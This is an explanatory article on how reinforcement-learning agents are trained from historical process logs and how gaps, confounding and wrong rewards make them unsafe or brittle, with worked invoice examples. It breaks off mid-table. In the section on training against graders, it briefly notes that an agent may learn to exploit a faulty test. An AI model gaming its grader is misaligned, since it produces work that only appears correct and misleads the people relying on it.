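# Training reinforcement-learning agents on historical process logs: how data quality and feedback errors produce unsafe or brittle automation

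## How an agent learns from a process log

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numbers that score the results of its actions. In the textbook case, it learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a score and adjusts what it does next. This suits games but is much harder to arrange in a bank or a hospital, where a bad trial loses someone money or harms their health. Developers have therefore turned to the process logs, also known as event logs, that most large organisations already keep. These are time-stamped records of the steps that staff and machines took in each case of a process, such as an invoice, a patient stay or a machine run. A log can hold years of decisions along with how each case ended, and an agent can learn from it without acting on the live process.

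Demand for workplace records has grown as developers build agents from language models. In *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl*, Stenlund (2026) reported that technology companies pay large sums for other firms' internal documents, emails and chats to train assistants that do office work on their own.

Organizations rarely kept these records to train agents. Staff log an invoice so that the company can pay it and an auditor can check it. Omissions and mislabelled entries that don't harm the accounts can still cause an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. The resulting automation may be unsafe, meaning it takes harmful actions that were scored as good in training, or brittle, meaning it handles familiar cases but fails when a supplier or rule changes.

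### From one row to a training example

Suppose a company's invoice log contains this row:

| Case | Time | Activity | Person | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041 | 3 March, 10:12 | Hold and query warehouse | Clerk 17 | €4,200 | Paid 5 March, no dispute |

Researchers who study process logs call a row of the log an event. *Learning When to Treat Business Processes* (2023) defines an event as an activity name, a case identifier, a timestamp and any further attributes. The events of one case in time order form a trace, and a log is a collection of traces. Reinforcement learning needs the same information arranged as a state, an action, a reward and a next state.

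The state is what the log records of the situation in which the clerk had to choose. In case 2041, the earlier rows show that the invoice has arrived, the warehouse has not confirmed delivery, and the amount is below €5,000. The state must exclude the outcome column, because clerk 17 did not know on 3 March how the case would end. The action is "hold and query"; the clerk could instead have approved or rejected the invoice.

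Someone has to write a formula for the reward. Suppose a hold loses 1 point for staff time, an undisputed on-time payment earns 10, and a payment that the company later has to claw back loses 50. The hold then earns −1, and the approval two days later earns 10. The next state comes from the following row of the case, which shows that delivery is confirmed and the amount is still below €5,000.

*Learning to act* (Branchi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2022) applies this conversion to a log of 150,370 Italian traffic fines. In its worked example, the police issue a €40 fine in January, send it eleven days later, add a penalty in March and receive full payment in July. The state consists of the last activity, the number of two-month periods since the fine was issued and whether the amount is below €50. Full payment earns 3 credits within six months, 2 within twelve and 1 after that, so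 this payment earns 2.

The choice of formula can matter a good deal. For a Dutch bank's loan log, the same paper assumed interest of 16 to 20%, depending on the size of the loan, and staff costs of €18 an hour. In *Learning optimal policies from event logs through reinforcement learning*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, Branchi, Buliga and colleagues (2023) used the same log but set interest at 15%, a figure they describe as arbitrary, and staff costs at €36 an hour. For the agent, this doubled the cost of an hour of work, although the log had not changed.

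In the follow-up, the researchers also had to decide whose decisions the agent should learn. The log records a customer's acceptance of a loan like any other activity, but the bank cannot choose it. For one of their two methods, the researchers therefore removed the customers' steps from the training examples and credited any reward to the bank's preceding decision.

### Return, value and the Q-learning update

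A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. The clerks follow one too, though it is mostly unwritten. The logging policy, often called the behaviour policy in papers, is the combined policy of the people, rules or software whose decisions filled the log. The agent looks for a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point in the case onward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return from the hold in case 2041 is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.

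The value of a state is the return that a policy earns from there on average. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. No column of the log contains either number. As Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the agent observes only immediate rewards and has to estimate value from them. Q-learning, an algorithm that Watkins introduced in 1989, does this one example at a time:

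Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how far one example moves the estimate. Suppose the agent rates the hold at 4, and in the next state it rates approving at 8, holding again at 3 and rejecting at −2. The target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. That exceeds the old estimate by 2.2, so with α = 0.1 the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × 2.2 = 4.22.

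The next row is the approval, which ends the case with 10 points, so the rating for approving rises from 8 to 8.2. That higher rating makes the target for the hold 6.38 on the second pass through the log, and the hold's rating rises to about 4.44. Over repeated passes, credit for a good ending spreads back to earlier decisions in this way.

The maximum covers every available action, including those that no clerk ever took in that state. If the agent mistakenly rates an untried action at 30, the target for the hold rises to 26, and nothing in the log will correct the mistake, which researchers call extrapolation error. Bista lists sufficient exploration among the conditions under which Q-learning reaches the right values. A live agent meets that condition by trying actions, but an agent with only a log is limited to the actions the clerks tried.

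### Three routes from a log to an agent

The most direct method is to train on the log's rows. Behaviour cloning does this without the rewards, teaching the agent to predict what the clerk did. If clerks approved 90 of 100 invoices that looked like number 2041 and held 10, the clone will mostly approve such invoices, even if the ten held invoices ended better. Its decisions stay close to those in the log, but *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that it often cannot do better than the logging policy, which is a problem if the log comes from mediocre decision-makers.

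Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards. It learns a policy from a fixed log, without trying actions out, and aims to improve on the people who produced the log. In principle, it can do so without any novel action. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if a dataset mixes good and bad behaviour, selecting the good already yields a better policy than the one that generated the data. Going beyond the logged behaviour is riskier. According to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, algorithms designed for live trial and error can fail catastrophically on a fixed log because wrong value estimates lead the policy into states that the data do not contain. Most offline methods therefore keep the agent close to the logged actions or deliberately lower the estimated value of poorly covered actions, which is called pessimism.

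Developers can also turn the log into a practice environment. One of the two methods in the 2023 paper by Branchi and colleagues groups similar partial cases into states, replays the log, and counts how often each action led from one state to another. If 30 of 100 logged customers accepted after a second offer, the simulated customer accepts with probability 0.3. The agent then plans with this model as if it were the bank's real process.

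An agent can also use recorded situations as starting points. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated food wholesaler and archived the state of the business on each morning of earlier runs. They then had a language model practise running the business from those mornings instead of copying the earlier agents' actions. On a business the model had not seen, the share of quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Profit rose by $1,489 a quarter, but with a standard error of $1,133, this was too uncertain to count as an improvement. A real company can't replay a morning exactly as the simulator can, so an agent that practises from real records needs a model of how customers and suppliers would respond, and that model is usually built from the same records.

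De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) argue in *SimBank* that simulators fitted to logs reflect the policy behind the log and are unlikely to produce accurate outcomes once an agent departs from past practice. They tested a related tool, RealCause, a neural network that learns from a log to generate the outcomes of actions not taken, and compared its estimates with the true outcomes from their own hand-written simulation of a bank. When the training log came almost entirely from the bank's usual policy, RealCause estimated that choosing actions at random would raise profit by 9%, but it actually lowered profit by 23%. The estimates varied widely over five repeats, so the 9% figure is imprecise, but on average RealCause rated random choice above a learned policy that was actually better. When trained on a log of randomised decisions, it ranked the methods correctly.

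The remaining route is to use the log as a set of problems with answers and train the agent on its own attempts at them. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used the public record of software development on GitHub, a site where programmers report faults and submit fixes. They collected events from 2015 to August 2024 and filtered 24 million accepted code changes down to about 11 million. For a selection of these, they gave a language model the fault report and the surrounding code, and the model wrote 16 attempts at a fix. Each attempt earned a score between 0 and 1 for its textual similarity to the accepted fix, or −1 if the format was wrong. An invoice agent trained this way would judge old invoices and be scored on how closely its verdicts matched the clerks'.

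Practice of this kind gives the agent a score for actions nobody took, which neither cloning nor offline learning can do. What the agent learns then depends on the grader, which is the test, program, model or person that scores the output. The similarity rule gives a correct fix a lower score if it looks different from the logged one. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends running the project's tests wherever they exist, because the goal is a fix that works. Tests have faults too, and an agent that practises long enough against a faulty grader may learn to exploit it.

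The selection of records also affects what the agent learns. In early trials, Wei and colleagues gave the model only the files that the accepted fix had changed, and it learned to edit every file it received. They had to add relevant files that the programmers had not changed.

### Decisions without alternatives

Clerk 17 held invoice 2041, and the company paid it two days later. If the clerk had approved it at once, the company might have saved the cost of the query, but it might also have paid for goods that never came. The log does not record what would have happened, and more rows of the same kind would not show it. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says offline learning is harder than learning by trial because nobody knows the consequences of the actions not taken, and the agent cannot test its guesses about them. A model fitted to the log will predict an outcome for any action,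 but the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that such a model suffers from the same shift away from the data as the value estimates do.

Comparing a case with similar ones in which somebody acted differently can be very misleading, as the traffic fines show. Branchi and colleagues searched the test portion of the log for cases in which the police had happened to follow the learned policy. Offenders had fully paid 90.9% of those fines, compared with 9.9% of the rest. In a simulation built from the same test log, however, offenders paid in full in 42.3% of cases under the learned policy and 41.7% under the department's customary choices.

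The paper treats the two comparisons as confirming each other. Both favor the same policy, but their estimates of its benefit differ enormously. A likely explanation is that an offender who pays at once gives the police little chance to depart from any policy, so prompt payers end up in the "followed" group however good or bad the policy is. The simulated margin is more trustworthy, though it also relies on counts from the log. In their 2023 paper, the researchers call evaluation on a test log inherently biased because the log reflects the policy that produced it.

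The log may even omit consequences of the action that was chosen. Bansal and colleagues note that when a shop runs out of an item, the sales log doesn't record the customers who would have bought it. An agent that treats low sales as low demand will order less, and the shop will run out again.

### Five defects

Much of what goes wrong on all three routes comes down to five defects in the data.

1. Missing coverage: the log contains too few examples of the situations the agent will meet or the actions it will consider. No clerk has ever approved an invoice above €50,000 without a second signature, so the log has no outcomes for that choice.
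2. Unrecorded causes: something influenced both the decision and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Clerk 17 holds invoices from one supplier after a worrying phone call that appears nowhere in the log, and when many of them end in dispute the agent learns that holding invoices causes disputes.
3. Wrong rewards: the number that scores the outcome does not measure what the organisation cares about. The company counts every invoice without a dispute after 30 days as a success, while duplicate payments come to light only in the year-end audit.
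4. Outdated records: the process has changed since the log was made, a change known as drift. Holds made sense while the warehouse confirmed deliveries on paper, and now that scanners confirm them within minutes a hold only delays payment.
5. Unknown provenance: nobody can establish where a record came from, who produced it, under which rules, or what happened to it since. "Clerk 17" is a shared login under which a script approves small invoices every night, and the agent copies the script as if it were a person's judgement.

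Even a large log can contain few examples of many state–action pairs. The Dutch bank's log holds 13,087 loan applications. After the 2023 paper condensed them into states, a quarter of the state–action pairs in the log occurred at most twice, and half occurred 11 times or fewer.

A public purchasing log has different gaps. *BPI Challenge 2019* (2019), a contest at the International Conference on Process Mining (ICPM), released 1,595,923 events on 251,734 purchase items from a multinational paint manufacturer. The log separates 607 human users from 20 automated ones, which is good practice, but the source system recorded no user for some events. The log also omits the approval workflow for orders and invoices, so an agent trained on it could learn what usually happens around an approval but would have no examples of approvals themselves.

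### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof covers every process that satisfies its assumptions, but a given invoice department may not satisfy them. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of such proofs, Steier (2025) warns that applying guarantees for linear models to arbitrary neural-network features can produce misleading confidence.

Controlled experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher damages the data on purpose and holds the rest fixed. A hand-written simulator also gives the researcher the true result of every action, but it sacrifices some realism. De Moor and colleagues describe theirs as only partially realistic, and it treats each loan application as independent, whereas real cases compete for the same clerks' time.

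Audits of real logs measure how common a defect is, but they don't show how an agent trained on the log would behave. Retrospective studies train policies on real hospital or business records. Because nobody has acted on those policies, their value can only be estimated from the same incomplete data. Deployed systems produce actual outcomes, although usually other changes are under way at the same time and the operator decides what to publish. An incident report can establish that a working system failed, but it seldom includes the number of runs without a failure.

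## What theory says about decisions the log rarely shows

An agent trained on a log chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Each estimate depends partly on luck, because the logged cases may have ended better or worse than usual, and luck has the most effect when there are few cases. Choosing the highest estimate therefore favours actions whose logged cases were lucky.

### Why the best-looking action disappoints

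Suppose a clerk can choose among five equally good actions, whose outcomes all follow a bell curve with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. With 4 records of each action, each action's average outcome in the log has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the highest of the five exceeds the true mean by about 0.58 on average. With 100 records of each, the excess is about 0.12.

Real logs seldom cover actions so evenly, and Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) point out in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* that one action with few records can be enough to mislead the agent. If four of the five actions have 100 records each and the fifth has one, the excess is about 0.45, nearly four times the excess with even coverage, although the log is only a fifth smaller. The fifth action looks best in about 46% of such logs.

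Choosing the action with the highest average in the log does no harm when all the actions are equally good. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example where it does harm. The best action always earns 0.5, while each of the others earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. Nearly every record is of the best action, but one of the others has a single record, which happens to be a 1. The agent picks that action and earns 0.25 less per decision, on average, than it would with the best one. They also prove that a longer log does not help in the worst case. For every log size from 500 records upward, there is a problem in which the best action accounts for about 91% of the data, but choosing the action with the highest average still loses almost 0.3 per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1.

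When the log has no record of an action, the estimate of that action's value has no evidence behind it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistake extrapolation error. They prove that Q-learning with a simple table treats an unrecorded action as if it ended the case with a reward equal to the starting value the programmer entered. Suppose that value is 0, and every logged way of handling a disputed invoice loses between 1 and 50 points. The agent will choose the action that no clerk ever tried, because its value of 0 is higher than the value of any logged action.

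A neural network replaces the starting value with a guess based on similar cases, and that guess can be arbitrarily bad if the log has none. Fujimoto and colleagues identify two further causes of error. A few records give a poor estimate of how often each next state follows an action. Training also gives the most weight to the situations most common in the log, which may not be the ones the new policy will encounter.

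### How the error grows over a long process

The Q-learning update passes these errors backwards, because the target for each decision includes the highest estimate at the next one. If there are ten decisions in a row, each with five equally good actions and 4 records per action, the agent overrates the last decision by 0.58 on average. That error carries over to the decision before it, where another 0.58 is added. By the first decision the total is 5.8, or 3.8 with a discount factor of 0.9.

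Fujimoto and colleagues express the general form of the error recursively. The error at one step is the mismatch between the true and logged frequencies of the next states, weighted by those states' estimated values, plus the discounted error at the next step.

Industrial plants have the same problem. In *HOFLON*, Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025) worked on automating reactor start-ups and paper-grade changes, which plants have long left to a few expert operators. They warn that standard methods grossly overestimate the value of settings outside the recorded range and then learn policies that exploit these overestimates.

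### Measuring coverage

Theorists measure how well a log covers a policy with the concentrability coefficient. For each situation and action, they take the share of its decisions that the new policy would spend there, d(s, a), and divide it by the share in the log, μ(s, a). The coefficient is the largest of these ratios:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Suppose an invoice log contains 1,000 decisions, 800 on small invoices and 200 on large ones. Policy A approves small invoices and holds large ones, while policy B approves everything.

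| Situation and action | Share of log | Policy A | Ratio for A | Policy B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, approve | 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 80% | 1.33 |
| Small, hold | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Large, hold | 19% | 20% | 1.05 | 0% | 0 |
| Large, approve | 1% | 0% | 0 | 20% | 20 |

The coefficient is 1.33 for policy A and 20 for policy B. If the clerks had never approved a large invoice, the coefficient for B would be infinite.

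The ratio can be much larger for whole cases than for single decisions. If every case passes through the same ten steps, and clerks choose at random between two actions at each step, a policy that always takes the first action has a coefficient of 2, because half the records at every step show that action. But only one case in 1,024 follows the policy through all ten steps, so the ratio for whole cases is 1,024.

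This matters for process logs, which often record just one outcome per case. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method that converts whole-case outcomes into estimated rewards for each step. How much extra data the method needs depends on the smaller ratio.

Early guarantees required full coverage, meaning a modest coefficient for every possible policy. The invoice log's coefficient is 20 by that standard, because approving every invoice is a possible policy, even if nobody wants it. Full coverage lets the agent compare all policies. Later guarantees require coverage of only one good policy. The agent can then get close to that policy's results without learning how bad the alternatives are.

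According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the number of records sufficient for this is proportional to the number of states, the coefficient of the best policy, and the square of the number of steps. It is inversely proportional to the square of the shortfall that the user will accept. Policy B therefore needs 15 times as many records as policy A, and halving the acceptable shortfall quadruples the number needed.

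According to the survey, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the logging policy if the coefficient is infinite, but this is a worst-case result. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that, for a single decision, a suitable method nearly matches any other policy the log covers. A log that omits the best policy may therefore still support a useful improvement.

### When good coverage is not enough

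These record counts depend on the number of states, which is manageable if a state consists of three short fields. If a state includes exact amounts, dates and free text, almost every invoice is a new state. Developers then use a formula or a neural network to generalise from one case to another. Several negative results concern this generalisation.

Their assumptions are about the set of value functions that the formula or network can represent. Realizability means that the set contains the true value function. Bellman completeness is stricter and means that applying one round of the Q-learning update to any function in the set gives a function that is also in the set.

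Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, describe each situation and action by d numbers, called features. They assume that the true value of every policy is a weighted sum of the features and that the log covers the features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary regression would then give accurate estimates. They prove that, for H decisions in a row, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy. With ten features and ten decisions, that is 5^10, or nearly 10 million records.

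The proof relies on one state at each step that is missing from the log. Its features combine those of the logged states so that its value is √(d/2) times theirs, where d is the number of features. The agent can calculate that value, but doing so multiplies any error by the same factor. With ten features, an error grows by a factor of 2.24 per step and about 3,100 over ten steps, so an error of 0.001 at the last step becomes about 3 at the first.

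Covering the features evenly is a weaker condition than it sounds, because the log in this example omits the states where the policy spends its time. The example therefore left open whether a small concentrability coefficient would be enough. Dylan Foster, Akshay Krishnamurthy and two colleagues answered that question in 2021 in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which is not the tutorial of the same name.

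They allowed two actions and a coefficient of at most 16 for all policies. They also allowed two candidate value functions, which between them gave the true values of every policy. Even under these conditions, the number of records any method needs grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. The cause is over-coverage, their term for a log that contains states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. Leftover test entries might add such states to an invoice log.

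Their second theorem covers logs that real policies produced, which cannot contain unreachable states. For these logs, the minimum grows either with the number of states, or exponentially with the coefficient or the length of the process.

Neither bound is alarming at moderate sizes. With a billion states, the first is 1,000 records, and with a coefficient of 64, the second falls to 4, in both cases before multiplying by an unspecified constant. But the theorems rule out a guarantee that holds regardless of the number of states, which a developer with free-text invoices would want.

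Full coverage and Bellman completeness together do give such a guarantee. However, Foster and colleagues note that adding one function to the set of candidate functions can destroy completeness. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) observes that a richer set may violate completeness more severely, so a larger network is not a safe remedy.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that completeness is not enough when the log covers only one good policy. In the paper's example, the first choice sends a case down one of two branches, and the better choice gives an immediate reward that is larger by a small amount Δ. Each branch leads through many intermediate states to a final state, where the log contains only one action. That action gives a reward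 of 1 on the good branch and 0 on the other. Two other actions are missing from the log, and one of them gives a reward of −2, so the agent should avoid both.

A random first choice loses about half a point on average. To do better, the agent can compare the immediate rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or 10,000 if Δ is 0.01. It can also work out which intermediate states belong to which branch, but this requires finding the same state in two separate records, which takes about √S records when there are S states. The candidate value functions don't help, because they give every intermediate state the same value.

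Process logs have case numbers that link the rows of a case, which would make this puzzle easy. Liu and colleagues therefore prove that a second version, for longer processes, stays hard even when the rows are linked. They also identify conditions that make learning possible again, including a clear gap between the best action and the next best, and a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

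### Marking down what the log rarely contains

Pessimism, the usual answer to poor coverage, lowers an estimate according to how little data supports it. For a single decision, Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse the lower-confidence-bound rule, which chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward − √( ln(2A/δ) / 2N )

Here A is the number of actions, N is the number of records of the action being scored, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. An action with no records gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, so it scores −1.

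Suppose there are three actions and δ = 0.05. Holding an invoice has 400 records with an average of 0.70, so the penalty is 0.08 and the score is 0.62. Approving without a check has 4 records with an average of 0.95, but the penalty is 0.77 and the score is 0.18, so the agent holds the invoice. It would switch if unchecked approvals still averaged 0.95 after 23 records.

Under this rule, the expected shortfall from the best action is at most a constant times √( C ln(2NA) / N ), where N is now the size of the whole log and C is 1 divided by the best action's share of it. Poor actions that look good in the log by luck no longer matter, however many poor actions there are.

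Jin and colleagues extend the idea to processes with many steps. Their method works backwards from the last decision and subtracts from each estimate a penalty at least as large as its likely error. With high probability, the shortfall is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

"Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?" divides the gap between a learned policy and the best one into three parts: error from choosing actions whose value was overestimated by chance, error from having too little data on the best policy, and imperfect optimisation. Pessimism, which lowers value estimates where data are scarce, removes the first part, but the paper proves that no method can remove the second.

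Counting records is hard when almost every state is new. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced *conservative Q-learning*, which lowers value estimates during training instead of relying on counts. An added penalty pushes down the values of actions that the new policy favours and pushes up the values of logged actions. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if the penalty is strong enough, the estimated value of the policy stays below its true value.

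The basic proof assumes an exact table and a log in which every action has some chance of appearing. The paper extends the proof to linear formulas and an idealised neural network. Liu and colleagues later gave the first guarantee on how many records the method needs when it generalises between states.

### The cost of staying near past practice

Under conservative Q-learning, the markdown depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the markdown as Pearson's χ², a standard measure of distance between two distributions, which is zero when the agent copies the logging policy exactly. In the earlier example, clerks approved 90 of 100 similar invoices and held 10, with better results for the ten. For one such decision, the distance is 0.11 for a policy that always approves and 9 for one that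 always holds, so the markdown for always holding is 81 times as large. Unless holding is much better or the penalty is weak, the agent will keep approving. More records help because a weaker penalty is then enough for the guarantee.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether pessimism should be preferred. If clerks recorded many bad actions but few good ones, a pessimistic agent picks a bad action, while an optimistic agent, which adds a bonus for missing data, picks a good one. For a single decision, they prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all have nearly the best possible worst-case performance. They also prove that any rule that is optimal for one problem does arbitrarily worse than the best rule on some other problem.

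Their own analysis still gives a reason to prefer pessimism. Pessimism needs plenty of records of one good action, while optimism needs plenty of records of every action worse than some good one. If two of five actions, chosen at random, are well recorded, pessimism has the better guarantee at least 90% of the time. The case is stronger for a company, because an optimistic agent would test its guesses on live payments.

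Copying the most common action can also beat pessimism. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half of the records for a single decision, the error from choosing the most common action shrinks exponentially as the log grows, while the error of the pessimistic lower-confidence-bound rule shrinks only with the square root of the log's size. But the most common action is unreliable when the best one makes up less than half of the records, and a company rarely knows which case applies.

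The results of pessimism also depend on what the agent is pessimistic about. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the data are consistent with two possibilities. In the first, action x gives a reward of 1 and action y gives 0. In the second, x gives 0.49 and y gives 0.51. Some methods train the agent for the possibility with the lower best reward, which is the second, so it chooses y. If the first is true, it gets 1 less than it could have. An agent that compares the worst reward of each action chooses x instead and loses at most 0.02.

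An agent can stay near past practice without repeating a past case, by combining a well-handled opening from one case with a well-handled ending from another. Durkin and colleagues penalise their controller for abrupt changes and for settings that depart from recorded combinations. In both of their case studies, the controller on average outperformed the best transition in the historical data.

### Accidents that have not happened yet

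An action can be dangerous even if the log contains thousands of records of it. Suppose clerks used a shortcut 3,000 times without an accident. If the true accident rate is p, the chance of seeing no accidents is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. At 95% confidence, the log rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, there would still be a 22% chance of no accidents in 3,000 uses.

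If a company uses the shortcut on 100,000 invoices a year, 100 accidents a year would be consistent with its records. To rule out rates above 1 in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 cases without an accident. Only records of the shortcut itself count, so if 30 of the 3,000 invoices went through it, the log rules out only rates above about 1 in 10. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, and 3,000 invoices from the same two suppliers are weaker evidence than 3,000 independent cases.

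Pessimism does not solve this automatically. Suppose the shortcut saves €20 per invoice and an accident costs €100,000. If one shortcut in 1,000 causes an accident, the company loses an average of €80 per invoice, but the log contains no accidents, so every reward in it is positive. The lower-confidence-bound rule requires rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. If the developer sets the worst logged outcome to 0, the accident's reward falls below 0 and the rule's guarantee does not apply.

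If the developer includes the accident, the penalty for 3,000 records comes to about €2,800 per invoice, far more than a saving of €20, so the agent would choose mainly by the number of records. The missing information about accidents has to come from outside the log, for example as a hard limit on what the agent may approve.

### From worst cases to ordinary logs

The negative theorems prove that hard processes exist. Mathematicians designed those processes to defeat every method, and the proofs don't show how often an invoice department or a hospital ward resembles them. In many everyday decisions, the best action may be clearly better than the next best, which is one of the conditions under which Liu and colleagues recover a guarantee.

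The positive theorems are hard to apply because they depend on a coefficient for the best policy, which nobody knows in advance. Steier adds that developers can rarely check completeness. They can still estimate coverage for a proposed policy, and Steier advises doing so before deployment. If coverage is poor, he recommends reporting a range for the policy's value and holding the policy back until more data are available.

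Even the least restrictive of these guarantees holds only if the log faithfully reflects how the process works. Jin and colleagues assume nothing about coverage and allow clerks to choose actions in any way. But they require that the reward and next state depend only on the recorded state and action, and that this relationship stay the same when the agent takes over. Clerk 17's worrying phone call violates the first requirement, and the warehouse's new scanners violate the second.

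## What theory says about unrecorded reasons and outdated records

Confounding occurs when an unrecorded cause affects both a decision and its outcome. It can make a useful action look harmful, because staff often take extra care with the cases that worry them most.

### A review that seems to cause errors

Suppose 200 of 1,000 invoices look suspicious to experienced clerks for a reason the log doesn't record. The clerks review 90% of these and 10% of the other 800. A review cuts the payment error rate from 50% to 20% for the suspicious invoices and from 2% to 1% for the others.

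| Invoices | Reviewed | Errors | Not reviewed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 180 | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| Other | 80 | 0.8 | 720 | 14.4 |
| All | 260 | 36.8 (14.2%) | 740 | 24.4 (3.3%) |

Reviews reduce errors on both kinds of invoice, but reviewed invoices still have more errors than unreviewed ones because most of them were suspicious to begin with. The log contains only the bottom row, so the agent learns to skip reviews. This raises the company's error rate from 6.1% to 11.6%, while reviewing every invoice would have lowered it to 4.8%.

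The bias can also make a harmful action look useful. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of hormone therapy after menopause. An observational study suggested that the therapy cut coronary heart disease by 40 to 50%, but researchers had to stop the therapy early in the parallel randomised trial because heart disease rose dangerously. One explanation is that the women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the records did not capture.

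More records of the same kind don't correct the estimate. With 260 reviewed invoices, the 14.2% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the log held a million invoices, the standard error would fall below 0.1 points, but the estimate would still be wrong, at 14.2%.

No analysis of the same columns can fix this, because a very different office could produce an identical log. Suppose clerks in that office review a random 26% of invoices and introduce mistakes as they do so, so that 14.2% of reviewed invoices go wrong, compared with 3.3% of the rest. Skipping reviews would be the right decision there, even though it is wrong in the first office.

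Pessimism doesn't solve the problem either. The log has 260 invoices with a review and 740 without, so a pessimistic agent lowers its estimate of the value of reviewing more than its estimate for not reviewing. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates gaps in coverage, which call for conservative methods, from confounding, which calls for causal adjustment. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the same distinction and warns that even good-quality data from a competent logging policy may not help.

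### Recording the reason or changing the decision

If clerks had ticked a box for every suspicious invoice, the agent could compare reviewed and unreviewed invoices separately for suspicious invoices and for the others. It would find error rates of 20% with review and 50% without for suspicious invoices, and 1% with review and 2% without for the others, so it would learn to review. The comparison would still rest on only 20 suspicious invoices that nobody reviewed.

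Recording the reason in only some cases may not be enough. If the clerks ticked the box for a random half of the suspicious invoices, the agent would review those and skip the rest, because among invoices without a tick, the reviewed ones would still show more errors (11.1%) than the skipped ones (2.7%). The overall error rate would be 8.6%, worse than the clerks' own 6.1%. Kallus and Zhou point out that nobody can verify from the data that a log contains every relevant reason, because that would require knowing how each case would have ended under a different decision.

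Randomising some decisions removes the need to know the clerks' unrecorded reasons. If coin tosses determine which of 1,000 invoices the clerks review, about 4.8% of the reviewed half and 11.6% of the other half will go wrong. That difference is about four times its standard error. The experiment produces about 21 more errors than the clerks' usual practice, and it works only if the clerks follow the coin tosses and later invoices resemble these ones.

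A company's records sometimes contain an accidental experiment, which statisticians call an instrument. An instrument is something that changes the decision, is unrelated to the hidden reason, and affects the outcome only through the decision. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), most work on confounded offline learning relies on causal methods such as the use of instruments.

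Suppose the last digit of the invoice number determines which of two clerks handles it. The first clerk reviews 26% of invoices, as above. The second is stricter and reviews 95% of the suspicious invoices and half of the others, or 59% in all. The stricter clerk's error rate is 5.5%, compared with 6.1% for the first. Dividing the difference in error rates by the difference in review rates gives a reduction of 1.9 percentage points in the chance of an error per additional review.

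The estimate now has the correct direction, but it differs from the 6.8-point benefit of reviewing every invoice instead of none because the instrument measures only the effect of the stricter clerk's additional reviews, which fall mostly on ordinary invoices. Each clerk would also have to handle more than 11,000 invoices before the difference in error rates reached two standard errors. If the stricter clerk also types amounts more carefully, the estimated benefit of reviews will include the benefit of careful typing.

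### Putting a limit on the hidden influence

When none of these remedies is available, Kallus and Zhou calculate how far a hidden reason could have distorted the results. They assume a limit, Γ, on how much it influenced the clerks' choice. The odds of that choice given only the recorded information may differ by a factor of at most Γ from the odds given both that information and how the case would end under that choice. If Γ is 1, there is no confounding.

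Standard methods weight each record by 1 divided by the probability of the logged choice. The clerks reviewed 26% of invoices, so each reviewed invoice has a weight w of 1/0.26, or 3.85, and stands for that many invoices. With hidden reasons, the true weight w\* is unknown, but it must satisfy

1 + (w − 1)/Γ ≤ w\* ≤ 1 + Γ(w − 1)

For Γ = 2, the true weight of a reviewed invoice lies between 2.42 and 6.69. The error rate for reviewing is lowest when every reviewed invoice with an error has a weight of 2.42 and every one without an error has a weight of 6.69, and highest when these weights are swapped.

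| Γ | Error rate if clerks review everything | Error rate if they review nothing |
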